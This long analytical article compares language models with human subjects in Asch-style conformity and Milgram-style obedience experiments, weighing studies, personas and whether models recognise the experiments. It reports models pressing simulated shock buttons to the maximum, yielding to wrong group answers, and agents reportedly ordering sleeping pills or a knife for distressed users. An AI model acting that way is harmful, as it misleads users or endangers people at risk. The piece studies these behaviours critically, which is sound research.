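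Across eight models and 100 such scenarios, the opponents made neutral or supportive public statements 64 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The strength of the authority behind the rule made little difference. Average conformity stayed between 80 and 88 per cent whether a few people had mentioned the rule casually or the head of an organisation had imposed it, and was highest after the casual mention.

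To test whether the agents were just doing what the prompt asked, YS removed the claim that others were in favour and the instruction to fit in. Conformity then ranged from 52 to 92 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 92 to 52 per cent, so much of its conformity had come from the prompt, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 barely changed. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. But the agents still had an assigned opinion to voice or hide, so even this version measures how characters behave rather than how the assistant does.

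The figures also don't measure yielding on a fact, because a rule about leaf blowers has no right answer. The group that the opponents faced was not unanimous either, since most of its members privately agreed with them. YS counted a neutral remark as conforming, so an agent that politely saw both sides was counted the same as one that praised the rule, although diplomacy is reasonable at a residents' meeting. An agent whose opinion comes from its prompt has no right answer to check the group's view against, unlike a model that gets a question right alone.

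### Against the human rates

Soffer and colleagues copied several of the situations for which human rates exist, so their models can be compared with people in each one. The figures below are percentages of critical trials. The models' groups were arbitrary and were called Blue and Green.

| Peers | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no labels | 25 to 37 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
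| All wrong, from the subject's own group | 58 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| All wrong, from another group | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| One right, the rest wrong, no labels | 5.5 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

The default assistant follows a unanimous wrong majority less often than people do, and the difference is largest when the majority belongs to the subject's own group. With one dissenting ally, the assistant conforms more than people do, at least for models that answer immediately. The ally made no difference to the average model. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, at 6.0 per cent, which is close to the human rate. The smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until nearly half their peers were correct. Bellina and colleagues found a more human pattern with images, where conformity fell markedly when even a fifth of the replies were correct.

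On factual questions that a model can answer reliably, the default assistant's conformity rate is therefore below the human range. The six of the 12 models that solved at least 70 per cent of the items alone followed the group on 10.4 per cent of trials. None of Soffer's prompts mentions Asch, which matters because Bose found that one model yielded far more when the prompt named the experiment.

On hard reasoning questions, the larger models of 2024 conformed at a rate of 23.5 per cent with unfamiliar peers, just below the human range, and 31.3 per cent with peers who had been right before, which is within it. But the human range comes from an easy task, comparing the lengths of lines, and people conform more when the lines are harder to tell apart. People would probably also conform more on questions as hard for them as BenchForm's were for these models, so the models may still conform less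 than people would.

The default assistant conforms at rates above the human range in some of the smallest models, which often can't do the task alone; in some image models when the group is large; and probably in GPT-4o on the psychiatric drawings. None of these results involves a current frontier model. The frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested did not shift towards an implausible word when the group favoured it, but shifted 49 points towards a plausible one. People have not answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether they would shift more or less.

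## How often does the assistant obey an order to cause harm?

In three versions of Milgram's experiment run on language models, the character giving the shocks gave the strongest one in 75, 20 and 79 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent for the men in Milgram's own experiment. The three rates don't measure the same thing, because the studies used different models and different characters. The character was a named volunteer in a story in one study and a teacher called Alice in another. In the third it was an AI agent, and if the agent refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. Only the 20 per cent rate comes close to describing the default assistant.

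### A volunteer in a story

The oldest of the three, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave the model the opening of a record of how Ms. Wagner or Mr. Lopez behaved in a study of memory and learning at Yale. The model wrote what the volunteer did next, but was not itself asked to shock anyone. It also classified each action, and a program added the next piece of script. The volunteers differed only in title and surname.

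Of 100 simulated volunteers, 75 continued to 450 volts, compared with 65% of Milgram's 40 men. Because Milgram's group was so small, the ten-point difference could easily be chance. Of the 25 simulated volunteers who stopped, 18 did so after 300 volts, when the learner starts pounding on the wall. The men who stopped in Milgram's experiment did so a few at a time, at each step from 300 to 375 volts.

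Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, identify the model as text-davinci-002, a GPT-3-era model that they note predates modern safety training. It was not answering as a chat assistant, and it wrote more of the scene than the volunteer's part. In one record, Ms. Wagner presses a red stop button that the setup never mentioned. In another, the experimenter steps in and says that the learner has had enough for the day, which the program counted as an early end. Because the model was writing the whole scene, it could make the experimenter relent, which Milgram's volunteers could not do.

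The simulated volunteers could also stop more easily than Milgram's men, who had to keep refusing through all four prods. Only two of the 25 early endings followed a full round of prods. The others came as soon as the model classified a sentence as stopping. Under Milgram's stricter rule, more than 75 volunteers might have reached the end.

Milgram's experiment was almost certainly in the model's training data, so the researchers also wrote a new scenario. The volunteer reads aloud to a sleepy driver in a simulator and presses a button that briefly submerges the driver's chamber in water whenever she drives dangerously. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she falls silent. Again, 75 of 100 volunteers continued to the end.

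This is good evidence that the model was not reciting Milgram's results, but weaker evidence that it hadn't recognised the plot, because the new scenario kept the paid volunteers, the random assignment of roles, the schedule of punishments and much of the wording of the prods. In one record Mr. Tran "breaks character" and says that submerging the driver seems cruel. "Breaks character" is a strange way to describe a volunteer who believes the experiment is real.

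Later writers can easily misreport the portrayal as the model's own conduct. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among simulated agents, seems to be describing this study when it says that models gave escalating shocks to a stranger. The study claimed only that the model's fictional volunteers behaved much as Milgram's real ones did.

### Eleven models and twelve buttons

Pihlakas and Dagohoy came closer to testing the model itself. They had 11 open-weight models play Alice, the teacher, and scripted the other characters. The experimenter reads out two words, and the learner, Bob, repeats them in the right or the wrong order. After a mistake, the experimenter asks Alice to press the next of 12 numbered buttons, and the model must begin its reply with PRESSED or REFUSE. Bob calls the first shocks barely perceptible. After the ninth and tenth buttons he asks them to stop the experiment,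 and after the eleventh he does not respond.

If the model refuses, the experimenter prods it to continue, up to five times in a run. The experimenter first explains that the shock will support Bob's memory, and the last prod repeats Milgram's fourth prod. If the model still refuses, the run ends.

Each model had 30 runs in each of eight conditions, which combined three changes to the basic procedure. Half of the conditions deleted the model's earlier comments from the conversation and left only the words PRESSED and REFUSE. Half replaced the last prod with a threat to shut the model down. Half inserted PRESSED on the model's behalf at every odd-numbered button. The condition with none of these changes is closest to Milgram's experiment. The table shows how many runs reached the twelfth button.

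| Model | Closest to Milgram (of 30) | Earlier comments deleted (of 30) | All eight conditions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 28 | 29 | 230 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 183 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 30 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 3 |
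| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 65 of 330 | 105 of 330 | 800 of 2,640 |

In the condition closest to Milgram's, 20 per cent of runs reached the last button, and the average run ended at about the seventh. The paper's abstract reports that most models "reached or approached" the final shock, which is true of the furthest that most models ever went. Three models produced 63 of the 65 runs that reached the last button, and six models produced none. With only 30 runs per model, a model with none could still have a true rate of about one in ten. Size does not explain the difference, since LFM2 and Mistral Small both have a nominal 24 billion parameters and are near opposite ends of the table.

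Runs of the same model could also differ sharply. MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused the first or second button, but in one of 30 runs it pressed all twelve without refusing.

The experimenter's insistence had less effect than the paper's emphasis on pressure suggests. Gemma never refused in its 15 complete runs, and in its other 15 it gave no more shocks after first refusing. In the same condition, nine of the 11 models gave, on average, less than one further shock after their first refusal. The exceptions were LFM2 and gpt-oss-20B. LFM2 typically first refused at about the ninth button and then continued to the end, with about two prods in each complete run. For most of the others, the number of complete runs depends on whether the model ever refused, and hardly at all on whether an authority could overrule the refusal.

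Milgram's men were much the same in this respect. Robbins cites the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who observed that only the fourth of the four prods was a direct order, and that nobody who heard it continued. The threat of shutdown also made little difference to the models. Across all conditions, 406 of 1,320 runs reached the last button with the threat in place and 394 without it. But the threat appears only after a model has refused five times, so many runs never included it.

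Deleting the model's own comments had a larger effect. DeepSeek-V3 went from no complete runs to 18, and Gemma from 15 to 30. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a model tends to continue the pattern of its recent output, so after a series of one-word PRESSED entries it tends to write PRESSED again, whatever is happening to Bob. If they are right, part of what looks like obedience to the experimenter is repetition. They have not tested this directly, but propose to do so by hiding the model's past actions from it.

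Pressing buttons on the model's behalf also raised the total, from 341 to 459 of 1,320 runs. Some of that rise comes from the model making six decisions instead of 12, which gives it fewer chances to refuse. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing for good at each button. It would finish a run of six decisions 74 per cent of the time, a run of 12 decisions 54 per cent of the time, and Milgram's 30 switches only 21 per cent of the time. A shorter panel therefore raises the obedience rate if refusals are random. Pihlakas and Dagohoy mention this possibility, but also that more buttons could increase obedience by making the escalation more gradual and building up momentum.

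The program that parses the replies can miscount refusals that ignore the required format, because it discards some of them and prompts the model again, possibly until it complies. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the program discarded more than a third of the replies from both gpt-oss models.

In all eight conditions, the experimenter asks the model to press the next button. None of them lets the model choose the voltage itself, as subjects did in one of Milgram's variants, so nobody can say how much of LFM2's 93 per cent is a response to authority and how much is a readiness to press whatever button comes next. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also ran no significance tests, and they switched off content filtering, so their rates may not hold for products that filter replies.

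### Agents told to imagine being human

The highest rate comes from an experiment by Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, and his team. He described it in a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The figures come from that interview, which doesn't break them down by model or give the full wording of the instructions.

The team tested several AI agents, which can carry out actions as well as answer questions, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The team told each agent that it was the teacher in a memory experiment and that a real student was in the next room, and did not reveal that the scene was simulated. Ben-Zion reports that 79 per cent went to 450 volts.

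He says the team repeated the experiment 80 times, which could mean 80 runs for each model or 80 in all. If it was 80 in all, about 63 runs reached the last shock, and with sampling error the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 87 per cent. The agents' rate would then be higher than that of Milgram's men, but only slightly higher at the low end of the range.

The rate is hard to reconcile with the other study, in which Kimi K2.5 never pressed the last button in 240 runs. If the team used only the four systems that Ben-Zion names and ran them equally often, the other three could have contributed at most 75 percentage points to the rate, so Kimi must have given the last shock in at least 16 per cent of its own runs. The discrepancy may be because Ben-Zion used a different version of Kimi or presented the task differently.

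One part of Ben-Zion's procedure could have raised the obedience rate by itself. The agents knew they were AI models, and some refused for that reason. The team then told them to imagine being human, without telling them how to behave or what to decide. Ben-Zion presents this step as neutral, but it changes the subject of the experiment from the default assistant to an imagined human. The procedure did not let the default assistant's reply, "I can't do this because I am an AI," stand as a refusal.

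The interview does not show how often this happened, and the answer could change the result a great deal. Suppose 63 of 80 runs reached 450 volts, but in 20 of those 63 the agent first refused because it was an AI. Then only 43 of the 80 agents, or 54 per cent, gave every shock as themselves, while the 20 that first refused gave them as imaginary people.

### Who is giving the shocks

All of these designs give the assistant some role to play. The simulated volunteers are clearly characters written by the model. In the Haifa experiment, the agents started as AI models in the role of teacher, and an unknown number were playing humans by the end.

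Alice is harder to classify as either a persona or the default assistant. She has a name and a job but no age, nationality or temperament, so she is much less detailed than the characters in most persona prompts. The threat to shut her down also makes sense only if she is a machine. But Pihlakas and Dagohoy wrote her opening lines and entered them in the conversation as if the model had produced them, so the model appears to have agreed to take part before it makes its first decision. A default assistant given the same request without those lines might have declined, and a procedure that begins after the agreement cannot detect this.

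Bose suspected that a name alone might lower a model's refusal rate, as his two personas did. If so, the name Alice could have made the models more compliant than the unnamed assistant would be.

The teacher's job may matter as well as the name. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, by Burton, describes research in which AI agents with lower status were more likely to comply with harmful requests than agents with higher status. The teacher in Milgram's experiment takes instructions from the experimenter, so assigning the role also assigns a subordinate position. An ordinary chat assistant takes instructions from its user, but it doesn't usually have a supervisor telling it that the protocol must continue.

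### Against Milgram's 65 per cent

If each run is counted as one person, LFM2's obedience rate of 93 per cent is above the human range of 50 to 65 per cent. Gemma, at 50 per cent, and gpt-oss-20B, at 67 per cent, are about level with people, and the other eight models are far below. Bob complains from the fifth button onwards, so the fairest human comparison is with the variants in which subjects could hear the learner's protests. Obedience rates in those variants fall in the same human range.

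The models also had an easier task than the men, who had to carry out a five-step procedure for every shock. Alice only has to press a button or refuse, because the scripted experimenter does the rest. A complete run therefore shows that the model was willing to give the shocks, but not whether it would have kept to the procedure while giving them.

The largest obstacle to the comparison is that Milgram's experiment depended on its subjects believing they were hurting someone, and we don't know whether the models believed this. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that the models thought the shocks were real or could have been, but they counted presses and refusals, which don't show what a model believed. Bob's pain reaches the model as text such as "Ouch", which the model may process as it would a line in a play. In that case, pressing the button is closer to writing a cruel character than to being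 cruel.

This could push the rate in either direction. A model that treats the scene as fiction may carry on to keep the story going because it sees no real victim, while one that treats it as a test of its ethics may refuse sooner than it would if it were operating a machine. A rate of 20 or 79 per cent would then reflect how the model interpreted the situation as well as how readily it obeys.

Ben-Zion concludes that the agents knew they had done wrong. His strongest evidence is that they later rated giving 450 volts as less moral than giving 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. These ratings show that the agents could rank the acts, but someone reading a novel can rank a murder as worse than a theft without believing that anyone has died. We would therefore expect the same ratings from agents that never thought a student was in the next room.

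Pihlakas and Dagohoy also report that models expressed distress while they went on pressing, as Milgram's subjects did, but they have not measured how often. In the 2022 simulation, Mr. Lopez sweats, shakes and becomes hysterical while still giving shocks, and finally runs from the room. His distress clearly belongs to a character. When the text comes from Alice, we can't tell from the wording alone whether the distress belongs to a character too.

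Another study by Ben-Zion's team gives the assistant an order without asking it to play a character. A user tells an AI agent that they are depressed or having thoughts of worthlessness, talks about something unrelated, and then asks the agent to order 20 packs of sleeping pills or buy a large knife. According to Ben-Zion, the agent often does so, and it is significantly more likely to comply with a risky request after the user has expressed severe distress, but he gives no rates. The study tests an assistant doing its ordinary work, though it does not replicate Milgram's experiment because the order comes from the person at risk instead of an experimenter.

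## Does the assistant yield because it recognises the experiment?

Psychology textbooks have described Asch's and Milgram's experiments for decades, so a large model's training text almost certainly contains both the experiments and their expected results. When a model gives the group's wrong answer, there are therefore three possible explanations. The model may be responding to pressure, as Asch's students did. It may have recognised the experiment and be playing a subject, who is supposed to conform. Or it may be repeating a memorised result, as it would finish a well-known quotation.

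An experimenter who leaves out the persona prompt means to measure the assistant itself. But if the acting explanation is right and the scene is familiar enough, the model may still play a character, the student in Asch's classroom. The yielding rate would then describe that character rather than the assistant.

### Bose's design

Bose designed his benchmark to tell these explanations apart. For each classic experiment, he varied three things independently.

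The prompts varied in label, material and persona. Named prompts identified the Asch conformity experiment, while blind prompts presented the task as routine and used no psychological vocabulary. The material was either Asch's lines or strings of invented symbols for the model to match. The symbol task was designed to have the same structure as the line task but little overlap with anything in the training text. Some prompts gave no persona, some gave the model an agreeable persona who values group harmony, and some described it as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

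In each trial, five scripted participants wrote their answers into a shared transcript before the model gave its own. Each combination had 20 runs and about 120 scored critical trials. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, all with open weights.

The three explanations predict different results. If pressure makes the model yield, the model should also yield in the blind condition. If the model is acting, it should yield once it knows which experiment it is in, whatever the material. If it is repeating a memorised result, it should yield mainly on the line task, because no textbook reports a result for the invented symbols.

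### Naming the experiment

The table gives the percentage of critical trials on which each model followed the wrong majority.

| Model | Material | Blind, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Symbols | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
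| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 0.0 | 39.2 | 85.8 |

In the blind condition, the default assistant hardly ever yielded. An observed rate of zero in 120 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, far below Asch's 36.8 per cent. The results on this task therefore don't support the pressure explanation for any of the three models.

That result may not extend to tasks where the model is less sure of its answer. One of gpt-oss-120B's replies gives the length of the correct line as 15 units, so Bose's prompt probably stated the lengths as numbers, which left the models no reason for doubt. Soffer and colleagues used rows of equals signs, which are harder to compare, and their 12 models followed the group on 13.3 per cent of trials without any mention of Asch. The frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested moved readily towards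 a word they might have written themselves, but hardly ever towards a far-fetched one. A group seems to sway a default assistant when the assistant is unsure of its own answer.

Naming the experiment made no difference to either Llama model, but it raised gpt-oss-120B's rate of yielding on the line task from zero to 83.3 per cent. When this model yielded, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In one reply it wrote that it was following the group's consensus, although the correct line was 15 units long. Bose warns that such an explanation is generated text and does not reveal the mechanism. Still, it resembles what some of Asch's subjects told him, that they had gone along so as not to spoil his results.

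### Remembering the result

If gpt-oss-120B had repeated Asch's published rate, it would have yielded on about 37 per cent of the line trials, but it yielded more than twice as often. It yielded on 39.2 per cent of the trials with invented symbols, which is close to Asch's figure, but a memorised figure should matter least on that material.

A model may remember that Asch's subjects conformed without remembering how often. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports a memorisation test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to say whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had found. It claimed to recall 14 but did not come close to the published effect size for any of them, which is some evidence that models remember studies without their numbers. Asch's study is far better known than a typical paper, so a model may well have memorised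 his figures. But a model that remembered only that subjects conform could easily overshoot the human rate.

With no persona, gpt-oss-120B yielded less than half as often on the symbols as on the lines. The familiar line task therefore seems to have contributed to the yielding, although a model that was only reciting a passage about lines should not have yielded on the symbols at all. For obedience, the closest equivalent is the sleepy-driver scenario in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, where the completion rate stayed at 75 of 100 when the story changed.

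If a model yields because it remembers the experiment, reminding it of the result should strengthen the effect. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested this on 30 classic social science studies. They asked eight models to predict which way each study's intervention had changed people's behaviour, then had the same models act as the participants. The score is the share of runs in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for predicting and 0.453 for acting.

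GLM-5.3's simulated participants scored 0.413 when given historical material about the classic studies and 0.520 when given the model's own prediction. Neither score differed significantly from 0.453. Rewording the instruction that set up the participants' role had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across versions that meant roughly the same thing.

The gap between predicting and acting counts against the idea that a model produces a result because it knows the result. This evidence bears only indirectly on the default assistant, because Zheng and colleagues gave every participant an age, an education and a personality, and most of the tasks involved interaction among several participants. The gap also nearly vanished in the six social psychology tasks, the category closest to Asch's experiment, where the models averaged 0.521 for predicting and 0.508 for acting.

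### One sentence of personality

The agreeable persona raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate to 96.7 per cent on the lines and 85.8 per cent on the symbols. Llama 3.3 70B, which had ignored the majority without a persona, followed it on 46.2 per cent of the line trials but only 3.8 per cent of the symbol trials. Bose takes this difference as a sign of recall, since the effect nearly disappeared when symbols replaced the textbook lines. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

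The symbols were harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10 per cent of them wrong when answering alone, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no mistakes. Bose corrects for these solo errors but says the correction only partly removes the problem. The difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3 70B's 42-point drop, because the solo error rate is too small to account for it and people conform more when a task is harder.

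A more basic weakness of the persona results is that the wording nearly states the outcome. Telling a model that it "values group harmony highly" is practically an instruction to agree, and telling it that it is comfortable disagreeing is practically the opposite instruction. Bose accepts this, and describes his persona results as the effects of particular sentences rather than of agreeableness as a trait. Those sentences also had a strong effect in another of his experiments, in which a scripted peer either did the model a favour or did not, and then made a costly request. The agreeable persona agreed every time and the disagreeable one almost never, with or without the favour.

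He also reports the agreeable persona's conformity rates only for the named condition, so we cannot tell whether an agreeable character would have followed the majority without being told about Asch.

Yet Llama 3.3 70B's results don't fit plain instruction-following either. The sentence about group harmony was the same for both kinds of material and doesn't mention lines, so a model that simply obeyed it should have gone along with the group on the symbols too.

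### Other experiments with their names attached

Bose ran four more experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone, and they show whether naming an experiment generally makes the model produce the textbook result.

In a framing experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They tend to choose the certain outcome when the options are described as gains, such as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as losses. The effect is the share of people who choose certainty under the gain description minus the share who choose it under the loss description, and it is about 50 percentage points. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B showed an effect of 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment and 62 points when it did. With invented scenarios, the effect when the prompt named the experiment rose to 79 points.

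Bose concludes that the model was not recalling a specific statistic, because recall would have produced a larger effect on the textbook scenario. The model may instead have learned a general script for how subjects in framing experiments behave. He used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase from 62 to 79 may be specific to the pair he chose.

The framing result is better evidence for recognition than the conformity result. The word "conformity" can itself prompt a model to conform, but the word "framing" doesn't indicate which option to take, so a model that shifts in the textbook direction must draw on some information about the experiment. When the experiment was named, the disagreeable persona reversed the effect, and gpt-oss-120B then preferred the gamble when the choice described gains. The persona's wording doesn't mention gambles, so the reversal looks like the behaviour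 of a contrary subject who knows the expected result and does the opposite.

Naming the experiment did not always produce the textbook result. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue with a failing project if they have already sunk money into it, but gpt-oss-120B showed practically no such effect in any condition. The task stated that continuing had poor prospects, which made the sensible answer obvious. But the correct answer was also obvious in the line-judgement task, and the model still went against it. If gpt-oss-120B plays the part of a typical human subject whenever it learns which experiment it is in, this result needs a separate explanation.

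Naming the experiment in the prompt also made little difference to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Either way, the model ignored the number when it could already answer the question and nearly copied it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that copying may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information.

In the last experiment, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups, and it sometimes refused. With either persona, it refused in at most 4.4 per cent of trials. With no persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent when the groups were admirers of Klee and admirers of Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent when a coin flip had assigned people to groups with nonsense names. Bose suggests that the label may have made it clearer in the coin-flip case that the exercise was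 harmless.

He almost missed these refusals because his program did not recognise their curly apostrophes and at first filed them as unreadable replies.

A model fully playing the part of a subject would divide the points, as the subjects did. On this task, the default assistant often answered as an assistant with ethical concerns about treating groups differently, even when the prompt called it a participant. The same model followed the expected script in one named experiment and declined to take part in another, so naming the experiment doesn't reliably turn the assistant into a compliant subject.

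### Recognising an experiment without its name

The blind condition works only if the model does not recognise the experiment from the task. A September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six frontier models the instructions from 576 simulations of social behaviour, collected from 350 papers, and asked them to infer what each simulation was testing. The models were right 65.2 per cent of the time overall, and about 84 per cent of the time for studies of conformity and peer influence.

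In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models, the average was 50.8 per cent. The two sets of papers differ, so the rise may not be due entirely to better models, but newer models probably recognise more experiments. If recognition changes how a model behaves, a current frontier model would be a worse subject for Asch's experiment than an older one.

A model may be able to name an experiment when asked without that knowledge affecting its answers to questions about lines. Bose's gpt-oss-120B was not among the six models, and nobody asked it to identify the blind task. If it did recognise the task, recognition alone produced no conformity, and the result when the experiment was named depends on something in the label. Otherwise, the blind condition worked as he intended.

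Some evidence suggests that recognising an experiment changes how models behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a rerun of a study of Fritz Heider's balance theory, which predicts that friendships and enmities in groups of three settle into certain patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt spelled out who liked whom, 60.7 per cent of the groups ended up balanced, and the models often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent. Part of the fall came from giving the agents more varied backgrounds, so recognition cannot have caused all of it.

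The same team reran an experiment on conformity. The original prompt told the model how many others had chosen each answer. In the rerun, the model had to gather the others' opinions from a round-table discussion. The odds that the model changed its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original. But a stated tally is also clearer evidence than a conversation, so the rerun can't separate the effect of recognising the experiment from the effect of stronger evidence.

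People also sometimes behave differently when they guess what an experimenter wants, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1959 study by Martin Orne, the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a later test on more than 12,000 people, where telling them the hypothesis did not change the results. Franzen and Mader found that excluding students who had guessed the purpose of their line experiment made no substantial difference. The 83-point jump in gpt-oss-120B is far larger than any effect in these human studies.

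### Recognition or instruction

Besides identifying the experiment, the named prompt contained the word "conformity", which is close to an instruction, and called the model a participant, which is a role even without a name or a temperament. gpt-oss-120B may have conformed because it recognised Asch's experiment, or because it treated the label as a request to conform. Bose acknowledges that his results don't distinguish between these explanations.

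His study is also a small basis for a general claim. He worked alone, ran three models through one provider, and found the effect of the label on conformity in only one of them. He used a single version of each task and did not test other temperatures. He calculated his confidence intervals as if the 120 trials in each condition were independent, but they come from 20 runs over the same few items, so the true uncertainty is larger. The jump from zero to 83.3 per cent is still unlikely to be chance, but the study does not show how many other models would do the same.

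He has proposed but not run the experiment he most needs, in which the prompt gives the task a wrong label. The prompt could, for example, call the line task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the majority, taking part in any psychology experiment would be enough to make it conform. If it stopped, the effect would depend on something specific to the Asch label.

Experimenters could then test the two parts of that label separately. One prompt would describe a replication of a study by Solomon Asch without mentioning conformity, and another would describe a conformity experiment by an invented psychologist. A surname contains no instruction, so a model that conformed on seeing only Asch's name would have to be drawing on information about his experiment from its training. A model that conformed equally in the invented psychologist's experiment would be responding to the word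 "conformity". A further prompt could keep the white cards and the seated students but omit both the name and the word, to test whether the scene alone is enough. Bose's software already supports unlabelled cues of this kind.

*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests another approach, using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B. Their training data should contain nothing about Asch's experiments, which date from the 1950s. If such a model followed a wrong majority after reading the words "Asch conformity experiment", it could only be responding to the ordinary meaning of the words. These models differ from gpt-oss-120B in many other ways, including their post-training, so the result would show how the label can affect a model without knowledge of Asch, but not how it affected gpt-oss-120B.

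## Where does the assistant's rate fall among those of assigned personas?

The default assistant's rank among assigned personas varies by model. In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 answered science questions with no persona and as nine demographic personas, while a partner disagreed with them. The default gave in more often than every persona in DeepSeek V3, less often than every persona in Gemini, and about midway between the extremes in GPT-4o. In two other studies, one on electric shocks and one on agreeing with users' opinions, the rate with no persona was nearer the high end of the range in most models, but only the second study tested a plain assistant.

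### A measure of position

To compare studies that use different tasks, we can express the default's rate as a position between the least and most yielding personas:

position = (default rate − lowest persona rate) ÷ (highest persona rate − lowest persona rate)

If the most stubborn persona yields on 10 per cent of trials, the most compliant on 50 per cent, and the default on 20 per cent, the default's position is (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.25. A position of 0 means the default yields as rarely as the most stubborn persona, and 1 means it yields as often as the most compliant. The position is negative if the default yields less often than every persona, and above 1 if it yields more often than every persona.

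The default's position depends on which personas the experimenter chose. In the example, adding a contrarian who never yields raises the default's position from 0.25 to 0.40, even though its own rate stays the same. The position is also unreliable when the personas hardly differ, because the calculation then divides by a very small number.

The default assistant's position between the same two personas can also differ widely by model. On Bose's line task with Asch's experiment named, gpt-oss-120B's rate was 0.86 of the way from the disagreeable persona's rate to the agreeable persona's, while Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.01 of the way.

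### Personalities in the shock experiment

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, gave the teacher in Milgram's experiment different personalities. They adapted the story format of *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, but dropped the volunteers' names and called the characters The Teacher, The Learner and The Experimenter. A line in the story's introduction listed the Teacher's traits as adjectives, each strengthened or weakened by a word such as "extremely".

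As in the earlier study, the model wrote what the Teacher did next, and a separate step classified the action. The run ended if the Teacher stopped, or if more than five attempts to make him continue failed at one stage. Zakazov and colleagues ran each personality 50 times and recorded the level at which the Teacher withdrew.

| Model | No traits | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Position of "no traits" |
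|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.44 | 33.92 | 5.54 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.38 | 35.36 | 24.74 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.62 | 27.14 | 15.44 | 0.78 |

For GPT-4o, the Teacher with no traits went 23.90 levels further than the most agreeable Teacher, and the least agreeable Teacher went 28.38 levels further than the most agreeable one. The Teacher with no traits therefore falls 0.84 of the way from the most agreeable to the least agreeable (23.90 ÷ 28.38).

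The three positions are close together but not equally precise. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-4o's position could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. Llama's could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2, because its runs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 13.34 levels for the Teacher with no traits. The position also depends on wording. When Zakazov and colleagues reworded the introduction and ran GPT-4o 20 times per personality, the averages were 26.80 with no traits, 35.32 for the least agreeable Teacher and 7.12 for the most agreeable, which gives a position of 0.70.

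They also tried the least and most conscientious Teachers. GPT-4o averaged 28.49 and 29.18 in these roles, both slightly below the 29.44 for the Teacher with no traits. The choice of personas greatly affects that baseline Teacher's position, which is 1.38 measured against these two instead of 0.84. But neither average differed significantly from the baseline, so the gap between them is probably chance, and the 1.38 means very little.

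The levels in the table are not Milgram's 30 switches, since some averages are above 30. GPT-4o's average therefore doesn't show that its Teacher nearly reached 450 volts. We can still calculate the assistant's position among the personas, because it doesn't depend on the unit. But that position is based on the average stopping level, whereas Milgram's 65 per cent is the share of people who went to the end. The most agreeable Teacher in DeepSeek V3 had an average of 24.74 and a standard deviation of 12.89, which suggests that some runs ended early and others went nearly all the way. A position based on the share of complete runs could be quite different.

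### What "no personality" means in that study

In the baseline, the model narrates in the third person the behavior of a human volunteer whose personality the prompt doesn't specify, so the baseline Teacher is not the default assistant. Zakazov and colleagues wrote the prompt this way to get the model's idea of how a given Teacher would behave, and hoped to avoid its opinion, perhaps learned from psychology papers, of what a Teacher ought to do.

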